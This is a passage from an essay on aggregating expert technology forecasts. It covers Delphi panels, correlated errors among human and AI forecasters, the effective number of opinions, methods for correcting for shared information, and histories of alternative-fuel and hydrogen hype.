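A technology forecasting platform that copies this rule should keep both the blind forecast and the revised one. The blind forecast is better for calculating a consensus, while the revised one is usually the expert's own best estimate. Hiding the consensus discourages both herding and anti-herding, though experts in a small technical field will still have heard one another's views for years.

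### Delphi panels and the pull of the majority

In the Delphi method, organisers show experts what the group thinks. Rowe and Wright (2001) write in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that anonymous panellists answer over several rounds, an organiser controls what information passes between them, and the average of the last round becomes the group's forecast. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) explains that the feedback may be individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments. Anonymity gives panellists less reason to protect their reputations, but they may still treat agreement as evidence.

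Rowe and Wright found that Delphi outperformed simple averages of judgments from people who didn't interact in 12 of 14 studies, according to Collins in *Improving deliberation*. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* cites a 2005 finding by Rowe, Wright and McColl that feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments.

This is hard to reconcile with the Estimize result, where seeing other forecasts made the consensus worse. The order in which people answer may explain the difference. Every Delphi panellist gives a first answer before seeing any feedback, so the first summary includes everyone's evidence. Before the switch, Estimize users made their forecasts one after another. Da and Huang found that early errors were more likely to remain in the final consensus when more of the later forecasters had looked at the page.

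Convergence between Delphi rounds does not by itself show that the panel is learning. The three experts who forecast 2030, 2040 and 2050 converged, and became more accurate individually, without any new evidence. A panel has learned something useful if its average moves closer to the outcome, and by more than the average of a similar panel that answers twice without feedback. For a machine due in 2045, organisers would have to check this on questions that resolve sooner.

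Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, raised the possibility that Delphi simply induces consensus. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory tests of one version of Delphi that lend this some support. Participants influenced one another substantially even though they were highly anonymous and saw little information, and even when the questions were purely logical. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. People who had admitted to being undecided did most of the learning.

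Those people are presumably also the easiest for a confident but mistaken majority to win over. Organisers could measure the majority's influence by randomly dividing a panel into three groups. One would see only the distribution of forecasts, another would see only the arguments, without being told how many people had made each, and the third would see neither. If the people who saw only numbers revised their forecasts much more than those who saw only arguments, popularity would account for most of the majority's influence. Deferring to the majority might still be sensible, so the organisers would also need to compare the three groups' accuracy on questions with known outcomes.

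### When forecasters consult the same AI

Forecasters may also come to agree without seeing one another's work, if they ask the same AI systems for advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. An error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and was above 0.7 for every pair. (Such correlations can also help to estimate an effective number of opinions.)

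Some of that correlation would appear between any two forecasters, because the same outcome is part of both errors. Two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads make identical errors, though neither is biased or has copied the other. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. A fair comparison would use people's errors on the same 568 questions.

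Spiro then looked for signs that models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before November with its first after the start of February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the forecasts the models would give (a correlation of 0.20).

That could happen without any influence, because the crowd and the models may both have been closer to the truth than the crowd had been earlier. Suppose the crowd gave an event a 40% chance in October 2022, and it later happened. Good news in December raises the crowd's forecast to 45%. A model tested in 2025 says 70%, perhaps because its training data included the same news. The crowd has moved towards the model, but nobody in it needed to consult one. To allow for this, Spiro estimated:

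crowd's shift = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (outcome − crowd's earlier forecast) + *b*₂ × (models' forecast − crowd's earlier forecast) + error

In the example, the outcome is 60 points above the crowd's earlier forecast and the model's forecast is 30 points above it. The coefficient *b*₁ measures movement towards the truth, and *b*₂ measures any further movement towards the models. Spiro's estimate of *b*₁ was 0.061, clearly above zero, and the estimate of *b*₂ was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025. A crowd 30 points below the models would move about 0.7 points because of them, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.8 points away from them to 2.2 points towards them.

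This null result is weak evidence about whether the models had an effect. If the true value of *b*₂ were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but the study's standard error implies that about 1,300 would be needed. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so they were stand-ins for the version of ChatGPT available then. The final outcome is also only a rough guide to that winter's news, which may have made the opposite outcome look more likely.

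Spiro also found that the crowd's biases across five subject areas already resembled the models' before ChatGPT was released. The correlation was 0.87, but with only five areas this could be chance. One explanation is that the models learned from the same public writing that had informed the crowd. If so, people and models can share mistakes without either having influenced the other. Spiro recommends a randomised experiment in which only some forecasters have AI assistance.

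### Detecting a push away from a popular view

None of these experiments was designed to test whether people abandon a view because it has become common, and counting those who move away from the crowd is not enough to show it. In the networks that Becker and colleagues studied, between 7% and 9% of first revisions moved away from the neighbours' average, even though participants were paid only for accuracy. Many of the participants who made these revisions may just have had second thoughts. To test whether experts abandon a view because it is popular, a panel has to compare experts who think the view is popular with similar experts who think it is less so.

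Organisers can create that difference without deceiving anyone. Suppose that in the latest survey, 60% of a large panel thought a cheap new battery would probably be on sale by 2035. Each member privately gives a probability. The organisers then show her the answers of ten colleagues, tell her that they drew these at random, and give her the same summary of recent evidence as everyone else. By chance, about one member in six will see at least eight colleagues who expect the battery by 2035, and about one in six will see four or fewer. Each member then gives a second probability.

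Because what each member saw was random, news that the organisers missed can't explain why those who saw eight supporters revised differently from those who saw four. Regressing the revisions on the number of supporters gives a slope that estimates the same quantity as *f* in the regression of revisions on popularity, without needing a perfect record of the evidence. However, the slope captures only the response to a list of ten answers, which is probably weaker than the response to several years of conferences and headlines.

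The organisers should also tell a random half of the members that their second forecasts will appear under their names, and promise the others anonymity. The next table shows how forecasts should differ between members who saw many supporters and members who saw few.

| What members do | Anonymous forecasts | Named forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from their colleagues | Higher | Higher by the same amount |
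| Herd to protect their reputations | No difference | Higher |
| Anti-herd to stand out | No difference | Lower |
| Sincerely doubt a view because it is common | Lower | Lower |

Members will probably do several of these things at once, and the effects may cancel. If learning raises forecasts by 4 points and a wish to stand out lowers the named ones by 4, the named forecasts will show no effect of popularity. The anonymous ones will still be 4 points higher, so comparing the two reveals the effect of wanting to stand out.

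The push away from a popular view may also take time to appear, so the organisers should ask for another forecast at the next survey, before showing anyone new answers. They should check whether members who originally saw many supporters of the early view have since moved away from it. They should also ask members what share of the panel they now think holds that view, because people who have compared notes in the meantime may no longer differ in what they think is popular.

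The same method could test whether specialists abandon a view to distinguish themselves from amateurs. Some members would see ten answers from specialists and others would see ten from interested outsiders, all accurately labelled. Specialists who care about status should retreat further from their view after seeing eight outsiders agree with them than after seeing eight fellow specialists agree. Because specialists might also learn less from outsiders, a smaller rise in their confidence would not be enough to show that status matters, but a fall would be stronger evidence.

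Detecting this effect takes many answers. Suppose members' revisions typically vary by 10 points for other reasons, and those who see eight supporters end up 3 points lower than those who see four. The organisers would need about 580 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get these from 29 experts if each forecast 20 technologies, with a fresh draw for each. If the effect appeared only in named forecasts, showing that named and anonymous forecasts differed in this way would take about four times as many answers, or roughly 115 experts.

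## Counting independent evidence and discounting a forecast

Twenty experts who influence one another may provide no more information than three who worked independently, even if each knows a great deal. To learn from their agreement, a forecaster has to estimate how many independent experts they are equivalent to, then decide how much to adjust her own forecast.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

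Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with related errors provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on this information tend to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, the effective number of opinions can be calculated from the variance of an average.

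Suppose *n* experts forecast the same date. Each expert's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρσ*², divided by *n*²:

variance of the average = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. The two are equal when:

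*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Twenty experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 therefore count as 20/6.7, or about three, independent experts. Three AI models whose errors correlate at 0.77, the figure Spiro found, count as about 1.2 independent models. The effective number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many experts are added.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Limit |
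|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the experts have no constant bias, which correlations don't detect. If the correlations differ, using their mean still gives the right answer for a simple average, but a weighted average may do better. Suppose nine of ten experts copied the same forecast and the tenth worked alone. The mean correlation is 0.8, so a simple average is worth only 1.2 independent opinions. Giving half the weight to the tenth expert raises that to two.

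*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) stresses that the correlation between forecasters' errors matters, not the spread of their forecasts. Two experts who say 2030 and 2050 may both have relied on the same mistaken cost figure. A less accurate forecaster can add more to a combined forecast than a more accurate one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the AI model Grok 4 ranked third for accuracy but was the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its errors had little in common with those of the other models.

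*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and the last four added only 0.2 of a vote. Correlations between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same total. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were right on 91% of those. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

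Kohli could measure the correlation over a thousand answers, but a new technology arrives only once. A panel's answers to short-range questions can provide an estimate of the correlation, though a poor one if there are few questions. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that estimating experts' skills and correlations adds errors, which may be why simpler methods often do as well.

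An analyst can also estimate the correlation between experts' errors from what the experts have in common. If they all rely on a paper that is typically off by four years, and each adds separate mistakes of about six years, the correlation is 16/(16 + 36), or 0.31. Broomell and Budescu modeled mathematically why experts agree in *Why Are Experts Correlated* and found that the correlation between the pieces of information experts use was central. Adding people who use different evidence therefore helps a panel with too few effective opinions more than adding people who use the same evidence.

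### Tracing forecasts back to their sources

Panel organisers can also ask experts where their views came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people may be treating one another's forecasts as independent when everything they know comes from the same ten or so people.

One reader replied with an example from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI would very soon pass a certain threshold. When the reader asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The reader then spoke to a couple of those people, who traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The forecast was right, since AI passed the threshold about a year later, but the dozen opinions may have amounted to only one independent opinion.

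Four questions would bring out most of this:

1. What probability do you give if you use only evidence and arguments that you have examined yourself?
2. What probability do you give once you also consider what other people believe?
3. Which source has moved you most since the last survey, and by how much?
4. What finding would make you undo that change?

The first question asks for what some forecasters call an independent impression. *Independent impression*, an entry in the same forum's reference pages, traces the idea to a 2008 discussion on Hanson's blog. Hanson later objected that there is a range between a personal impression and a borrowed belief, and asked where a fact from an encyclopedia would fall. Experts will draw the line in different places, so organisers should give examples and keep them the same from year to year.

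Comparing the first two answers over time shows how a view is spreading. Suppose the average answer to the second question rises from 20% to 40% between two surveys, while the average answer to the first rises only from 20% to 25%. Three quarters of the rise in the second answer came from experts deferring to others. They may have been right to defer, but there is much less new evidence for the view than the 20-point rise suggests.

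As with blind and revised forecasts on Estimize, the first answers are usually better for calculating a consensus, and the second for an expert's own decisions. But answers to the first question can still share evidence, because two experts who each read the same paper carefully will both count it as something they examined. The third question helps with this, provided that the organisers follow each source back to the original measurements. Suppose ten experts have raised their chances of a cheap new battery by 2035:

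| Source the expert names | Experts | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's paper | 3 | The laboratory's tests |
| A review article | 3 | The same tests |
| A colleague's talk | 1 | The same tests |
| A manufacturer's data | 2 | A trial production line |
| The expert's own work | 1 | Her own experiments |

The experts name five kinds of source, but seven of the ten shifts stem from one set of tests, so three is a reasonable first estimate of the effective number. It may be slightly low, because some of those seven experts probably checked the paper for mistakes. One document can lead to even more revisions, as a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did for AGI forecasts in November 2026.

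Answers to the fourth question may lower the estimate. If the two experts who cite the manufacturer and the seven who rely on the laboratory would all change their minds on learning that the battery's electrolyte breaks down in heat, then their nine forecasts depend on the same assumption.

Experts may not know what persuaded them. Another reader of the forum post warned that when someone gives technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons when they are using them as an excuse to defer to the speaker. Experts also hear a filtered set of arguments, because people who expect early dates are more likely to pass on arguments for early dates.

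An experiment could test for such excuses. The organisers would find a famous person and an unknown person who make the same argument, then show each expert the argument under one of the two names, chosen at random. If experts change their views more when they see the famous name, yet both groups say that only the argument persuaded them, their stated reasons are partly rationalisations. The famous person's support could still be good evidence, but it is one person's support, however many experts cite the argument.

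The fourth question provides an easier check. If an expert said that a failed heat test would change her mind, but she keeps her forecast when the test fails, she probably had some other reason for the forecast.

### Asking experts to predict one another's answers

Two other methods are meant to correct for shared information without tracing it. In both, people give their own answer and predict what everyone else will say.

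Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because they knew it was a large and historic city, and they expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than people had predicted on average, and "no", the correct answer, got more.

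The theory behind the rule involves two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes, and if it weren't, 60% would. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, which is lower than the average prediction and shows that Philadelphia is not the capital. Votes alone couldn't show this, because most people say yes in both worlds.

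Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals (48%) and small for general knowledge questions (14%). Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to price paintings. For a $100,000 painting, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive paintings are rare, and a majority vote counted this shared knowledge once per person.

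The rule could go badly wrong during a fashion by selecting whichever view is gaining support. Suppose 60% of experts in last year's survey expected a technology by 2035, and experts simply repeat that figure when asked to predict this year's result. If support has risen to 75%, the early view is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it, whatever caused the rise. If support then falls to 65% while experts predict 75%, the rule rejects the early view, although most experts still hold it.

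*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposed a correction called pivoting for forecasts of dates and other quantities. Suppose a well-known paper gives a date of 2035 for a new machine. Many engineers have also run their own tests, whose results average 2045, the true date. Each engineer gives equal weight to the paper and her own tests, so their forecasts average 2040, five years too early.

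Now each engineer guesses the average of her colleagues' forecasts. She knows they have read the paper, and her best estimate of what their tests show is her own forecast, so she guesses a date halfway between 2035 and her forecast. These guesses average 2037.5, earlier than the actual average forecast of 2040. The gap shows that the engineers' private evidence supports a later date than the consensus.

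If *f* is the average forecast, *g* the average guess and *w* the weight on private evidence, the corrected date is *f* + (*f* − *g*)/*w*, which here is 2040 + 2.5/0.5 = 2045. Organisers don't know *w*, so Palley and Soll's simplest version treats it as 1 and adds the gap, *f* − *g*, once, which gives 2042.5. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds the gap twice, which matches the corrected date of 2045 only because the engineers used equal weights. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, twice the gap is the largest correction that never does worse on average than the plain mean.

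Rilling tested the double correction on twelve datasets, including calorie counts, grocery prices, biased coins and basketball games. It was more accurate than the plain mean on all twelve, reducing the typical error by 1% to 30%. For probabilities, Palley and Soll found that their own correction worked best when the true figure was near 50% and less well near 0% or 100%, where many forecasts of early arrival lie.

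Neither method can recover evidence that nobody has. If every engineer had relied only on the paper, they would all have said 2035 and expected everyone else to do the same, leaving no gap to correct. The double correction also triples any exaggeration. If the engineers each moved their dates two years later to stand out, but still expected their colleagues to average 2037.5, the corrected date would move six years later, to 2051.

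A harder problem is that nobody can check the result on a question that won't resolve for decades. Pivoting assumes that private evidence, averaged over a large crowd, points to the truth. That is reasonable for grocery prices, which people have seen in shops, but engineers in 2026 may have no evidence that settles a date in the 2040s. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence", since the answer the evidence best supports may still be wrong. A panel could test both methods on its short-range questions. For long-range questions, it should publish the corrected figure next to the ordinary consensus and treat a large gap between them as a reason to find out what private evidence the experts have.

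### Working out a discount

Suppose an outsider gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, or odds of 0.25 to 1. Ten experts then announce that they have moved their forecasts earlier. Any one of these shifts alone would justify multiplying her odds by a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

If the ten shifts are independent, she should multiply by 1.5 ten times, or about 58 in all. If they all come from one source that the experts merely repeated, she should multiply by 1.5 once. If the errors in their evidence correlate at 0.3, ten shifts count as 10/3.7, or 2.7, so she should multiply by 1.5 to the power 2.7. (This last step is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and the ten pieces of evidence are equally strong.)

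| How the shifts are related | Effective number | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 57.7 | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 43% |
| One shared source | 1 | 1.5 | 27% |

The answer depends heavily on the correlation, which she can only estimate roughly. A correlation of 0.1 would give 68%, and one of 0.5 would give 34%. Mapping the sources can narrow this range. If the ten shifts trace back to three independent sources, as in the battery example, and each source multiplies the odds by 1.5, the answer is 46%.

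If she read the shared paper before settling on 20%, ten experts who repeat it give her no reason to change her estimate.

Experts who didn't shift matter just as much, though they rarely announce it. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of shifting if the technology will arrive early and a 20% chance if it won't. A shift then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and staying put multiplies them by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If the ten who shifted came from a panel of forty whose members judged independently, and the other thirty stayed put, all forty together multiply the odds by 1.05. The outsider should move from 20% to 21%, whereas counting only the announcements would have moved her to 94%.

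### The argument from fashion

People often say that a view is fashionable and should therefore be discounted. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Many experts have recently come to hold the view.
2. Most of them did so because others held it, and not because of evidence they had examined.
3. An opinion formed in this way adds little evidence to the opinions it copies.
4. So the number of experts who hold the view overstates the evidence for it.
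5. So anyone who became more confident by counting those experts should return to the confidence that the independent evidence supports.

The first premise is easy to check by surveying the same people repeatedly. The second is much harder to check, and people who call a view fashionable often support it only by pointing to the first. They would need something like the survey answers people gave before and after deferring to others, a randomised experiment, or revisions that followed a view's popularity when the evidence had not changed.

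The third premise is mostly right, but copying is a matter of degree. An expert who follows a colleague after checking her calculations adds some evidence, and so does one who knows from experience which colleagues tend to be right. The conclusion applies only to people who relied on the number of supporters. An engineer who became convinced by testing the battery herself has no need to discount her view, however fashionable it has become.

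#### Popularity often follows evidence

Good arguments persuade people, so true views should become popular more often than false ones. Suppose 60% of true views in a field become popular and only 20% of false ones do. Learning that a view is popular should then triple the odds that it is true. If the field is prone to fashion and 40% of false views become popular, popularity should still multiply the odds by 1.5. Popularity would count against a view only if false views became popular more often than true ones. That could happen where startling claims attract attention and the truth is usually dull, but anyone who claims it is happening in a particular field would need separate evidence.

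The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a related point in a passage quoted in *Collective Wisdom*, a 2011 post on the blog Crooked Timber. If crowds were wise only because independent errors cancel, science would progress faster if scientists stopped reading one another's papers, which is hard to believe.

The effective number of opinions is compatible with Shalizi's point because it measures how much a group adds to one member's opinion, not how accurate the group is. Suppose twenty isolated experts have independent errors of about fifteen years each. Their average is typically off by 3.4 years. Now suppose that reading one another's work cuts each expert's error to four years but makes the errors correlate at 0.5. Their average is then typically off by 2.9 years, even though the twenty count as 1.9 opinions. An outsider should trust the second group more, but the twentieth member's agreement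 with the other nineteen should add little to her confidence.

#### The backlash may be as fashionable as the boom

Sceptics also read one another. A reader of the post on deference describes "anti-deference", in which a community rejects the views of experts who contradict its main story. If a critic the community doesn't take seriously says that AGI is far away, its members might even respond by expecting AGI sooner.

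Discounting only one side can produce a worse forecast than discounting neither. Suppose that, after the ten experts shifted towards an early date, six others shifted towards a late one for unrelated reasons, and that each of these six shifts alone would divide the odds by 1.5. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the six count as 2.4 independent opinions, and the outsider should end up at 22%. If she counted all sixteen experts at face value, she would reach 56%. If she discounted the ten for following fashion but counted the six in full, she would fall from her initial 20% to 6%, even though more experts had moved towards the early date than away from it.

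#### A discounted opinion is not evidence for its opposite

In the example of the ten experts, even the heaviest discount for a shared source left the outsider at 27%. If she learned that the source had no evidence, she should return to 20%. The fact that the experts followed a fashion could not justify going to 10%, because an expert who copies without evidence would have said the same thing whether the technology was coming early or late.

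To go below 20%, she would need a reason to think the technology is less promising than she first believed. A fashion can provide one indirectly if it attracts laboratories that test the technology and can't make it work. But their failures are equally strong evidence whether they chose the technology because it was fashionable or for better reasons.

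## Waves of enthusiasm for energy and other technologies

Discounting a forecast for fashion requires some idea of how often fashion influences forecasts. Energy technologies offer several decades of booms and disappointments to study, but accounts of them tend to mix dated forecasts with press attention (how much journalists write about a technology and how favourably) and investment (what companies and governments spend on it).

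Only forecasts with known dates can show directly that fashion has changed what experts predict. A newspaper may stop writing about hydrogen cars because its readers already know the story, even if engineers' opinions haven't changed. Spending on a factory may peak years after the decision to build it.

The series can even move in opposite directions, as they recently did for low-emissions hydrogen, which is made with clean electricity or from fossil fuels with carbon capture. According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), capital spending on low-emissions hydrogen projects nearly doubled in 2025, to almost $7 billion. But the IEA's *Middle East crisis exposes vulnerabilities in global hydrogen supply chains* reports that the output developers had announced for 2030 fell by about a quarter between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the review.

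### One car fuel after another

The search for a replacement for petrol is the strongest candidate for a fashion in energy technology. Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, tracked *New York Times* coverage of seven kinds of vehicle from 1980 to 2013. Their search returned 9,310 articles, which they narrowed to 963.

Five coders read these articles and marked each statement about a technology's benefits or drawbacks as positive or negative. Melton and colleagues measured society's expectations by subtracting the number of negative statements from the number of positive ones. They defined hype as a period when coverage was growing and becoming more favourable. They also collected figures on research funding from the US Department of Energy and on prototypes from the world's 15 largest carmakers.

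| Technology | Wave of hype | Share of new US car sales in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 1988–1989 | 0.0% |
| Natural gas | 1989–1993 | 0.5% |
| Plug-in electric | 1993–1995 | 0.5% |
| Hydrogen | 1999–2008 | 0.0% |
| Hybrid | 2003–2010 | 2.9% |
| Biofuel | 2004–2008 | 12.2%, mostly run on ordinary petrol |
| Plug-in electric, second wave | From 2008 | 0.7% (2014) |
| Hydrogen, possible second wave | From 2013 | 0.0% |

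Coverage of all the technologies together grew from about two articles a year in the early 1980s to about 80 a year after 2008, and the hydrogen, hybrid and biofuel waves overlapped for several years. Although the sequence looks like a series of fashions, each replacing the last, journalists didn't have to drop one technology to take up another.

Policy also changed during every wave. In 1990 General Motors showed a prototype electric car, and California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their sales there emission-free by 1998. Coverage of electric cars rose from about one article a year in the 1980s to 25 in 1994, while annual federal funding grew from $17 million to $102 million. In 1996 carmakers persuaded California to relax and delay the rule, and the boom faded. Because such a rule makes electric cars more likely to succeed, sensible observers would have become more hopeful when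 California adopted it and less hopeful when the state relaxed it, even if they had never read one another's opinions.

This doesn't rule out fashion, because politicians may have written the rules in response to popular enthusiasm. Melton and colleagues chose the policy events by judgement and say they can't rank their importance. Their measure of tone is also rough. Each coder agreed with the rest of the group on 86% to 92% of judgements, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.57. The large swings in the number of articles are therefore more reliable than the small changes in how favourable they were.

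The second wave of enthusiasm for electric cars also shows why a technology shouldn't be dismissed just because people have been excited about it before. Melton and colleagues thought it was too early to call plug-in cars a success. By 2024, plug-in cars made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide.

### Hydrogen's booms and declines

Hydrogen has gone through enough booms to allow a closer look at what changed each time.

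The boom in hydrogen cars began when carmakers and officials realised that batteries could not easily satisfy California's rule. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors each announced that it would sell hydrogen-powered vehicles by 2004. Carmakers showed an average of 15 prototypes a year between 1999 and 2003, before press coverage and favourable comment peaked. In 2003 California let carmakers use fuel cell vehicles to comply with its rule, and President George W. Bush proposed $1.3 billion for hydrogen research. People therefore had reasons for optimism besides hydrogen's popularity, since batteries had disappointed and policy had become more generous.

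Popularity is harder to rule out as an explanation for the next few years. The carmakers' deadline passed in 2004 with virtually no hydrogen cars on the market, yet Melton and colleagues found that favourable statements increased most between 2004 and 2007. Federal funding also grew, from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, which may have justified some of this optimism. But this is the only period in this history when confidence grew after a clear public failure.

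The decline was better justified. Coverage fell after 2007, as the Tesla Roadster and the Chevrolet Volt brought attention back to electric cars. In 2009 the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, told Congress that hydrogen cars were unlikely to reach a mass market within 20 years. By 2013, federal funding had fallen to less than a third of its 2007 level.

Chu's forecast runs until 2029 and looks right so far. Zaremba (2026), in *Only 7% of Global Green Hydrogen Capacity Was Finished on Schedule*, reports that California has about 14,000 registered hydrogen cars, that the number fell for the first time in 2025, and that hydrogen costs four times as much per mile as petrol. If officials abandoned hydrogen cars partly because others were doing so, following the fashion made their forecast more accurate.

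#### The boom of the 2020s

Seven carmakers promised fuel cell cars again in 2013, and by 2015 Hyundai and Toyota were leasing a few in the United States. The larger revival of interest in hydrogen came around 2020 and focused mostly on industry, shipping and energy storage. In the IEA's *Low-emissions hydrogen projects are set to grow strongly despite wave of cancellations*, the agency's director, Fatih Birol, attributes the jump in investors' interest to hydrogen's potential to help countries meet their energy goals. By his account, policy was at least part of the cause.

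During this boom, developers' near-term plans shrank while their longer-term plans grew. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2024) tracked 137 projects announced for 2022 that were meant to make hydrogen from water using renewable electricity. Over three years, the capacity that developers expected in 2022 and 2023 fell sharply as each year approached, while announcements for the period after 2024 surged. The shortfall in 2022 was more than 3 gigawatts. Zaremba estimates that 7% of the capacity planned for 2023 was finished on schedule.

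Optimism about the late 2020s therefore grew while projects due sooner were failing to appear, as one would expect if developers were following each other rather than their own results. But an announcement isn't quite a forecast, because it costs little and a developer may make one to attract a partner or be ready for a subsidy, without thinking the plant will probably open on time. Better subsidies could also have made later projects more promising than earlier ones.

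The next turn was downwards. The IEA's successive reviews give potential output in 2030, in millions of tonnes a year:

| Review | All announced projects | Committed or likely to operate by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | Not compared here |
| 2025 | 37 | About 10 |
| 2026 | 27 | Just above 6 |

DevelopmentAid's *Clean hydrogen growth slows but expansion continues* reports that natural gas, the usual source of ordinary hydrogen, became cheaper, while inflation raised the price of electrolysers, which split water to make clean hydrogen. Buyers were also scarce. According to the IEA, firm contracts backed only about 20% of the volumes in new purchase agreements in 2025.

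Part of the fall is weak evidence of what anyone thinks of hydrogen, because a project that slips from 2029 to 2031 drops out of the 2030 total even if its developer is still just as confident that it will go ahead. The IEA's *Only a small fraction of the total project pipeline can realistically start* notes that projects typically take three to six years, and estimates that half of those announced will start later than their developers said. As 2030 gets closer, the count loses delayed projects as well as cancelled ones.

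The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2025* (2025) considered whether this was another hype cycle like those of the 1970s, 1990s and early 2000s, and argued that a closer look showed clear progress. The evidence since then is mixed. Spending nearly doubled in 2025 and installed electrolyser capacity doubled to 4 gigawatts. But the IEA had expected close to 5 gigawatts, according to Argus Media, and a year later it cut its estimate of committed and likely output by about 40%. Decisions to build new electrolysis plants also fell in 2025 for the first time. Spending probably rose anyway because companies were building plants they had approved earlier.

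Interest in hydrogen rose again in 2026, following another change outside the industry. The conflict in the Middle East disrupted fertiliser and fuel supplies, and governments began looking for alternatives. The IEA says that swings in fossil fuel prices can temporarily narrow hydrogen's cost disadvantage, but not by enough to get new plants approved without policy support. Low-emissions production was still almost 1 million tonnes in 2025, out of more than 100 million tonnes of hydrogen used worldwide.

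Reports of a hydrogen revival need careful reading. In September, McDonnell (2026) reported in *Hydrogen investment projected to hit a bureaucratic cap on growth* that investment would reach a new high in 2026. BusinessGreen's *Global clean hydrogen industry celebrates doubling in production over past year* (2026) cites the Hydrogen Council, an industry body, for investment of more than $130 billion. The IEA expects nearly $10 billion for 2026, so the Council must be counting much more than one year's spending. The IEA also found that production grew by 20% in 2025 rather than doubling, though the two organisations may have measured different periods.

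### How Gartner draws its hype cycle

Many people would explain hydrogen's history with the hype cycle, which the research company Gartner introduced in 1995. On Gartner's chart, a breakthrough or publicity event sends interest up steeply to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations". Interest then drops into a "Trough of Disillusionment" before climbing more gently to a plateau, where the technology enters ordinary use.

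Gartner's analysts draw the curve first and then decide where on it each technology belongs, although the result looks like a graph of data. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain that analysts place technologies by consensus. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* adds that they consult stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from clients. An analyst who thinks that interest in a technology has faded will put it in the trough. The curve always rises after the trough, so the chart can't show that technologies usually recover.

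Linden and Fenn say that media hype drives the first part of the curve, while performance and adoption mainly drive the second. A technology could go through the whole curve without any expert revising a forecast.

Their exceptions make the model hard to refute. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies go round repeatedly, "ghost" technologies stay in the trough for a long time, and others die before reaching the plateau. Almost any history fits one of these descriptions. (Their phoenixes include artificial intelligence, which had already had several booms.)

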